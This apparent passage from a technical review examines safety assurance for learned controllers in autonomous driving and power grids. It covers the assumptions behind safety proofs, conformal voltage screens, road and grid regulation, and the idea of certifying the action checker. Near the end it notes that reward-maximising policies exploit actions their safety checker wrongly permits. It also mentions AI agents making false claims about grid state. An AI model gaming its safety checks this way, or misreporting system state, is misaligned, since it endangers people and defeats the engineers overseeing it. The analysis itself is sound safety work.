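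### When a proof's assumptions fail

Even a correct safety proof may not apply to a car whose brakes or surroundings differ from the model. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, add a correction to an existing driving policy. They first estimate the policy's feasible set, the states from which it would stay safe forever. They then estimate the recoverable set, the states from which the policy alone would eventually crash but a corrected one could return safely to the feasible set. The correction is active only in recoverable states. The car avoids collisions as long as every disturbance leaves it in one of the two sets.

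Suppose the original policy never brakes harder than 4 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs 50 m to stop, while full braking at 8 m/s² needs 25 m. If an obstacle appears 40 m ahead, the state is recoverable, so the correction applies full braking and the car stops in time. On a wet road, however, the car may be able to brake at only 4.5 m/s². The software still classifies the state as recoverable, but the car needs 44 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 23 km/h.

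The proof assumes that taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and that this next state is known in advance. In practice, neural networks also approximate the two sets. In simulations on nuPlan, which included a test on 1,708 scenarios, the correction reduced safety incidents by 48%, leaving just over half of them.

Errors in perception cause similar failures. *Safe Autonomous Driving with Latent Dynamics and State-Wise Constraints* describes a method that learns to recognise unsafe situations from images, and acknowledges that the method sometimes mistakes an unsafe image for a safe one. The constraint cannot help in those cases, because the software treats it as already satisfied.

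### Conformal screening of voltage controllers

A learned voltage controller sets the output of inverters and batteries on a local network. A conformal screen checks the controller's actions quickly and with a statistical guarantee. The screen needs a fast prediction of the highest voltage an action will cause and a set of past cases with known results.

Suppose an engineer has 99 past cases and ranks them by how far the true voltage exceeded the prediction. The 95th error in this list, say 0.008 per unit, becomes the safety margin. If a new case comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the margin at most 5% of the time. For n cases and a permitted error rate α, the margin is the error at position

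k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With a voltage limit of 1.05, the screen passes an action only if the predicted voltage is at most 1.042. The guarantee holds for any prediction method, including a neural network, but a poor predictor needs a larger margin. A larger margin causes more false alarms, in which the screen blocks a safe action. For example, the screen would block an action with a predicted voltage of 1.045 even if the true voltage were 1.046, which is within the limit.

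The 5% is a share of all actions, not just those that pass. If only a fifth of actions pass, up to a quarter of those could be unsafe. A controller that acts every five minutes could take an average of 14 unsafe actions a day without exceeding the 5%.

The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. *GridAnchor* (2026) uses a conformal test to flag false claims that AI agents make about a grid, and its guarantee limits false alarms, not missed violations. The false-alarm rate was 5.07% in normal operation, close to the 5% target. It rose to 16.74% for true claims made in the same time step as a false one, which is when operators would most need to know which claims to trust. The guarantee did not apply to these claims because they were not exchangeable with the calibration data.

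A voltage screen would have the same problem if residents of a street installed solar panels after the engineer collected the data. Retraining the controller could also invalidate the margin, because the new policy may choose actions for which the predictor is less accurate.

One remedy is to plan for some change. If new conditions could raise the probability of a large error by up to 2 percentage points, the engineer can aim for 3% instead of 5% and use the 97th error as the margin. The screen then blocks more safe actions.

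*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes two other options. Engineers can reweight old cases if they know how the probabilities have changed, but they seldom do. They can also use an adaptive method that adjusts the margin as new errors arrive. This keeps the long-run error rate on target under any change, but violations can still cluster in a short period, such as a sunny afternoon.

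A filter can also correct an action instead of blocking it. *Distributionally Robust Safety Filter for Learning-Based Control in Active Distribution Systems* (Nguyen and Choi, 2023) describes a filter that changes the policy's action as little as needed to keep the network within its limits with a chosen probability, even if the model is somewhat wrong. In tests on 33-bus and 123-bus systems, the filter greatly reduced violations during training.

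### Tests outside the simulator

At least three research groups have tested learned driving policies on full-size cars. Two of these tests are the Audi trial by Klimke and colleagues and the Mcity tests in Michigan. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* describes a third, in which Isele and colleagues took a policy trained in simulation and checked it on an autonomous vehicle, using data from a left turn at a T-junction in Mountain View, California. In light traffic the policy often waited briefly after the way was clear, but it moved off more promptly when traffic was dense. None of these tests was large enough to measure a crash rate on public roads.

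Other real-world tests provide less direct evidence. Hu and colleagues tested their method on a small ground robot, whose mistakes do little damage. The Lincoln in the accelerated tests was a real car, but RL controlled the virtual traffic around it. Yan and colleagues compared their system with ten people in a driving simulator with a moving platform and a virtual-reality headset, which is a better human baseline than one person using arrow keys.

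Driverless taxis now cover far more distance than any of these experiments. Liu and colleagues report that Waymo served ten US cities by early 2026. But they find that companies disclose little about their testing procedures, so the taxis' record cannot show whether a particular mask or shield works.

No masked or shielded RL policy appears to have controlled a live public grid in a published trial. The live trials that Su and colleagues list were in building cooling and coal combustion. The evidence for voltage control, frequency control and line switching comes from simulation.

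### Assumptions and evidence compared

The table lists each main method's claim, most important assumption and supporting evidence. "None" means the method has no guarantee of its own, even if it performed well.

| Method | Main assumption | Grade of claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy mask for lane changes | The rules match the real danger | None | Faster training in simulated merging |
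| Cost limit | Training estimates the average cost correctly | Expected | Simulation; average costs often exceeded the limit |
| Merging shield with braking | Others hold their speed; braking is safe | None | 5 collisions in 1,200 simulated drives by Li and colleagues' full system |
| Reachability check with a fallback | Others stay within stated limits; sensors are accurate | Hard | No self-caused collisions in replayed traffic |
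| Correction in recoverable states | Every disturbance is recoverable; the model is exact | Hard in theory | 48% fewer incidents in simulation for Guan and Li |
| One-step grid simulation | The grid model is right; a safe action exists | Hard for one step | 20 to 30 simulated episodes per test; overloads after outages |
| Safe set for grid frequency | Disturbances stay within bounds; the linear model covers the grid | Hard | Simulation of a nine-bus grid |
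| Robust voltage filter | Model errors stay within the assumed range | Probabilistic | Simulated 33-bus and 123-bus networks for Nguyen and Choi |
| Conformal screen | New cases are exchangeable with old ones | Probabilistic, averaged over cases | False alarms of 5.07% in normal operation and 16.74% beside false claims in *GridAnchor* |

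## What road and grid authorities require

In Europe, a manufacturer must get approval for an automated driving system before selling cars that use it. A grid operator needs no comparable approval for control-room software, but must keep the grid within its limits whatever software it uses. Neither sector's authorities have a separate test for an action mask or a learned policy, so developers have to apply rules meant for whole vehicles and grids.

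### When nothing has broken but the car is wrong

Engineers use different standards for accidents caused by a malfunction and accidents that happen when every part works as designed. If a car changes lane into a motorcycle because a memory error corrupted the policy's output, the cause is a malfunction. The same crash could happen without one if the policy's training included few motorcycles.

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which deals with malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and whether anyone could still prevent the harm. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. An unsafe lane change at motorway speed with no attentive driver would probably be rated D. For a learned policy, the developer must show that the computer runs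 the network correctly and detects its own faults. That evidence does not show that the network learned the right behaviour, and the standard has no requirement specific to RL.

ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. Engineers search for conditions that trigger a dangerous response, remove or restrict the ones they find, and test until they can argue that few unknown ones remain. The fuzzy rule that allowed a lane change 23 metres in front of a much faster car is this kind of hazard, because software could carry it out correctly and still cause a crash.

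ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. (A PAS is an ISO specification that needs less consensus than a full standard.) Developers have to set safety requirements for the AI component, justify its training data and argue that its remaining errors are acceptable. An assessor can inspect the images used to train a pedestrian-recognition network, but an RL policy produces its own data by acting in a simulator, so the assessor would also need to examine the simulator and the reward.

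UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is about the safety case, a structured argument that links claims about safety to evidence. Developers must show that they have considered a long list of hazards, but the standard sets no maximum crash rate. They must also choose indicators that would reveal a false claim after release. If a safety case predicts that one lane change in 100,000 will force the vehicle behind to brake hard, and the fleet's actual rate is one in 10,000, the argument has failed even if nobody has crashed.

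All four documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), contain legal versions of the same two ideas: "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions, and "operational safety", which concerns problems such as missed detections, fog and foreseeable misuse. The rules count lane choice and gap acceptance as part of the driving task, so a manufacturer has to account for a lane-change policy. The articles do not mention machine learning or RL.

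The same regulation defines risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. The definition makes no exception for crashes that other drivers cause. The Munich studies left those crashes out, so their zero crash figures cannot show whether a vehicle meets this legal standard.

### The UN rules on automated driving

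On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It voted twice because countries belong to two different agreements. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the results as UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 one. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The 1998 agreement, which covers the US, Canada and China, has no mutual recognition. Each member of the 1998 agreement decides through its own national process whether to adopt all or part of the text, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

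Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force as of early December 2026. An official of the responsible UN working party told AFP in June that he expected it to take effect in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the start date about a month after the vote, but January fits better with the 1958 agreement, which gives its members six months to object to a new regulation.

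Under the new rules, a manufacturer must:

- run a safety management system that auditors can inspect;
- show that its simulators and other test methods are credible;
- submit a safety case;
- monitor its vehicles on the road and report serious events;
- fit equipment that records safety-relevant data.

WAM also reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. But the rules set no single measure of performance, according to the law firm Sidley in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe an approach that relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers can therefore present a mask or a reachability check as evidence, but the outcome then depends heavily on how well the assessor understands it.

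The requirement for credible simulation would be hard to meet with the published evidence on most learned drivers. Li and colleagues, for example, trained and tested their merging policy in the same simulator, so their collision counts do not show how closely the simulated traffic resembles traffic on a real slip road.

Regulators have discussed RL, but mainly to describe it. A paper for the UN forum, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, names RL among the main approaches to AI in vehicles. It states that regulated safety systems do not learn while in use, and that retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and assess again before a controlled software update. The industry associations CLEPA and OICA asked for clarification of a statement on AI in the draft rules in *ADS* (2025). UNECE's summaries of the two regulations list no requirement specific to RL. Siddartha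 Khastgir, a safety researcher who worked with governments on the rules, calls them technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, is more detailed on fallbacks. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. When a level 3 or 4 system cannot continue driving, it must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it must at least be able to stop in its own lane. A shield whose only fallback is to slow down, like the one in the merging study, would not be enough.

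The UN rules will change too. A working group will meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 to begin a second phase, and final draft amendments are due by January 2029.

### Grid rules bind the operator

The reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) require transmission operators to assess the state of their grid every 30 minutes, according to a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report on control-room tools. One of these tools, real-time contingency analysis, checks whether the grid is N-1 secure. A 2017 EU guideline on system operation gives European operators similar N-1 duties. These duties are the same whether a person or an RL agent picks the switching action, and NERC's standards appear to contain no requirement specific to RL.

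A switching agent that acts every five minutes could act up to six times between two of these assessments. If its shield checks only for present overloads, the grid could spend nearly half an hour in a state where it would not survive a line failure. Many control rooms run the assessment more often than the rules require, but running it before each action would be safer.

Simulating every outage case is practical for one action but not for thousands. The test grid of Westerbeck and colleagues has 752 outage cases. If each simulation took 10 milliseconds, an illustrative figure, checking one action would take about 7.5 seconds, and checking a shortlist of 512 would take more than an hour on a single processor. The agent would have to propose only a handful of actions, or the operator would need many processors.

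Grid operators have so far described AI mainly as an adviser. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, says that machine learning can help staff decide faster by giving them real-time insights and recommendations. NERC-certified staff still make the decisions. Their review is a safeguard only if they have time to judge the advice, can see the result of the contingency analysis, and do not accept every suggestion automatically.

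Security rules also restrict where the software can run. Slides from a US national laboratory, NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), state that NERC's rules on protecting critical infrastructure currently prohibit cloud services. This is a bigger obstacle for large language models than for a switching policy, which is usually small enough to run on a computer in the control room.

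### What the EU AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act has extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data quality, event logs, human oversight and robustness. The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. Managing road traffic here means running the road network, such as its signals, and cars fall under separate vehicle laws.

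The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for electricity supply and road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the Act links to existing product law. Even then, most of the Act will not apply directly to cars. EU lawmakers are instead to write equivalent requirements into vehicle law, but no date has been set.

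The 2026 regulation also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A switching agent that can black out a hospital seems to meet the second condition. A company could argue that its agent only saves money, since under an introductory recital, systems meant solely for purposes such as automation or performance optimisation have no safety function. However, the recital is only a guide to interpreting the binding text, which includes the condition about dangerous failures.

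The Act may apply less readily to the shield, because it does not treat software as AI if the software only carries out rules that people wrote. An ordinary power-flow check would therefore probably not count as AI by itself. The legal duties would then apply to the learned policy, although the shield provides most of the safety. A provider could avoid this by presenting the policy and the shield as one system.

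Companies would assess a grid agent themselves, because biometric systems are the only ones on the high-risk list that can require an outside assessment body. The new regulation's closest reference to RL is a code for "AI systems that learn from their environment". The code describes which technologies an assessment body is competent to examine and sets no requirements for the technologies. A recital in the original Act mentions RL, but as a way to train general-purpose models.

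The high-risk rules do not apply to systems in service before the deadline unless their design later changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation does not specify whether retraining a policy with the same network and reward is a significant change, so an operator who installs an agent in November 2027 and retrains it every month could not tell from the regulation whether the rules apply.

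### The evidence an assessor would need

No authority has published a checklist for either kind of controller. The table applies the requirements above to a lane-change policy with an action mask and to a grid-switching agent with a simulation shield.

| Part | Masked lane-change policy | Shielded switching agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mask or shield | Proof that it blocks every manoeuvre its model classes as unsafe; limits on acceleration as well as lane choice; longest computing time | A check of each action for overloads now and after each listed outage; proof that no command can bypass it; computing time during an emergency |
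| Model behind it | Braking measured on wet roads and worn tyres; rates of missed vehicles; how often drivers exceed the assumed limits | Predicted flows compared with measured ones; line limits and protection settings agreed with neighbouring operators; effects of late or missing data |
| Fallback | Tests from every stage of a lane change, including with a failed sensor | A plan for states in which every action fails the check, including doing nothing; enough time for a person to take over |
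| Learned policy | Details of the simulator, reward and software version; collisions and unfinished drives, with and without the mask | Details of the training grid and outages; results with and without the shield; comparison with an agent that never acts |

The model is likely to need the most work in both cases. Suppose a follower is closing at 20 metres per second, reacts after one second and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 20 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 70 metres to avoid a collision. The mask therefore depends on rear sensors that can reliably detect a motorcycle at 70 metres. If their reliable range is only 50 metres, even a perfect proof about the mask does not rule out a collision.

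The fallback differs more between the two sectors. A car can usually stop somewhere fairly safe. A grid has no equivalent, because power keeps flowing while the software is idle, and an overloaded line may disconnect within minutes. An assessor should therefore ask for more evidence about handover to a human operator for grid software than for a driverless car, where there may be nobody to take over.

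### Certifying the checker instead of the policy

Nobody can inspect a million network weights and conclude that a policy is safe, so many engineers propose certifying only the component that checks its actions. They argue that the policy can cause harm only through its actions, and that every action must pass the checker, which allows only those that keep the system safe under stated assumptions. They conclude that the system is safe as long as those assumptions hold, however bad the policy is.

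ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent components, develop one of them to level D and apply only ordinary quality management to the other. The checker would be the level D component, and the policy would be the other. The checker is also better suited to certification because it is smaller and doesn't change when developers retrain the policy.

Making a safety check independent of the policy is hard because even separate components may share inputs. If a driving policy and its action mask use the same camera data, neither can account for a motorcycle missing from that data. A grid-switching agent and its shield have the same problem if both rely on a false report that a breaker is open.

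The main objection is that the checker offers no protection from hazards outside its model. Suppose its assumptions fail in one of every 10,000 merges, and the policy does something dangerous in 10% of those cases. That gives one dangerous action per 100,000 merges, or about two a day in a fleet of 100,000 cars that each merge twice a day. A better policy, dangerous in only 1% of such cases, would reduce this to one every five days. Both fleets use the same checker, so the difference comes entirely from the policy, which nobody certified.

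Training can make the problem worse because a policy that maximises reward will tend to use any profitable action that the checker wrongly permits, as the heating controllers of Ceusters and colleagues did. An assessor therefore cannot assume that the checker's error rate on random actions also applies to a trained policy.

Certifying the checker is still the best available starting point, because an assessor can rely on proofs about it. Certification should reduce the evidence needed about the policy, but not eliminate it. The assessment after each retraining should include cases that break the checker's assumptions, such as a driver who accelerates through a red light or a power line whose real limit is lower than the one in the database.
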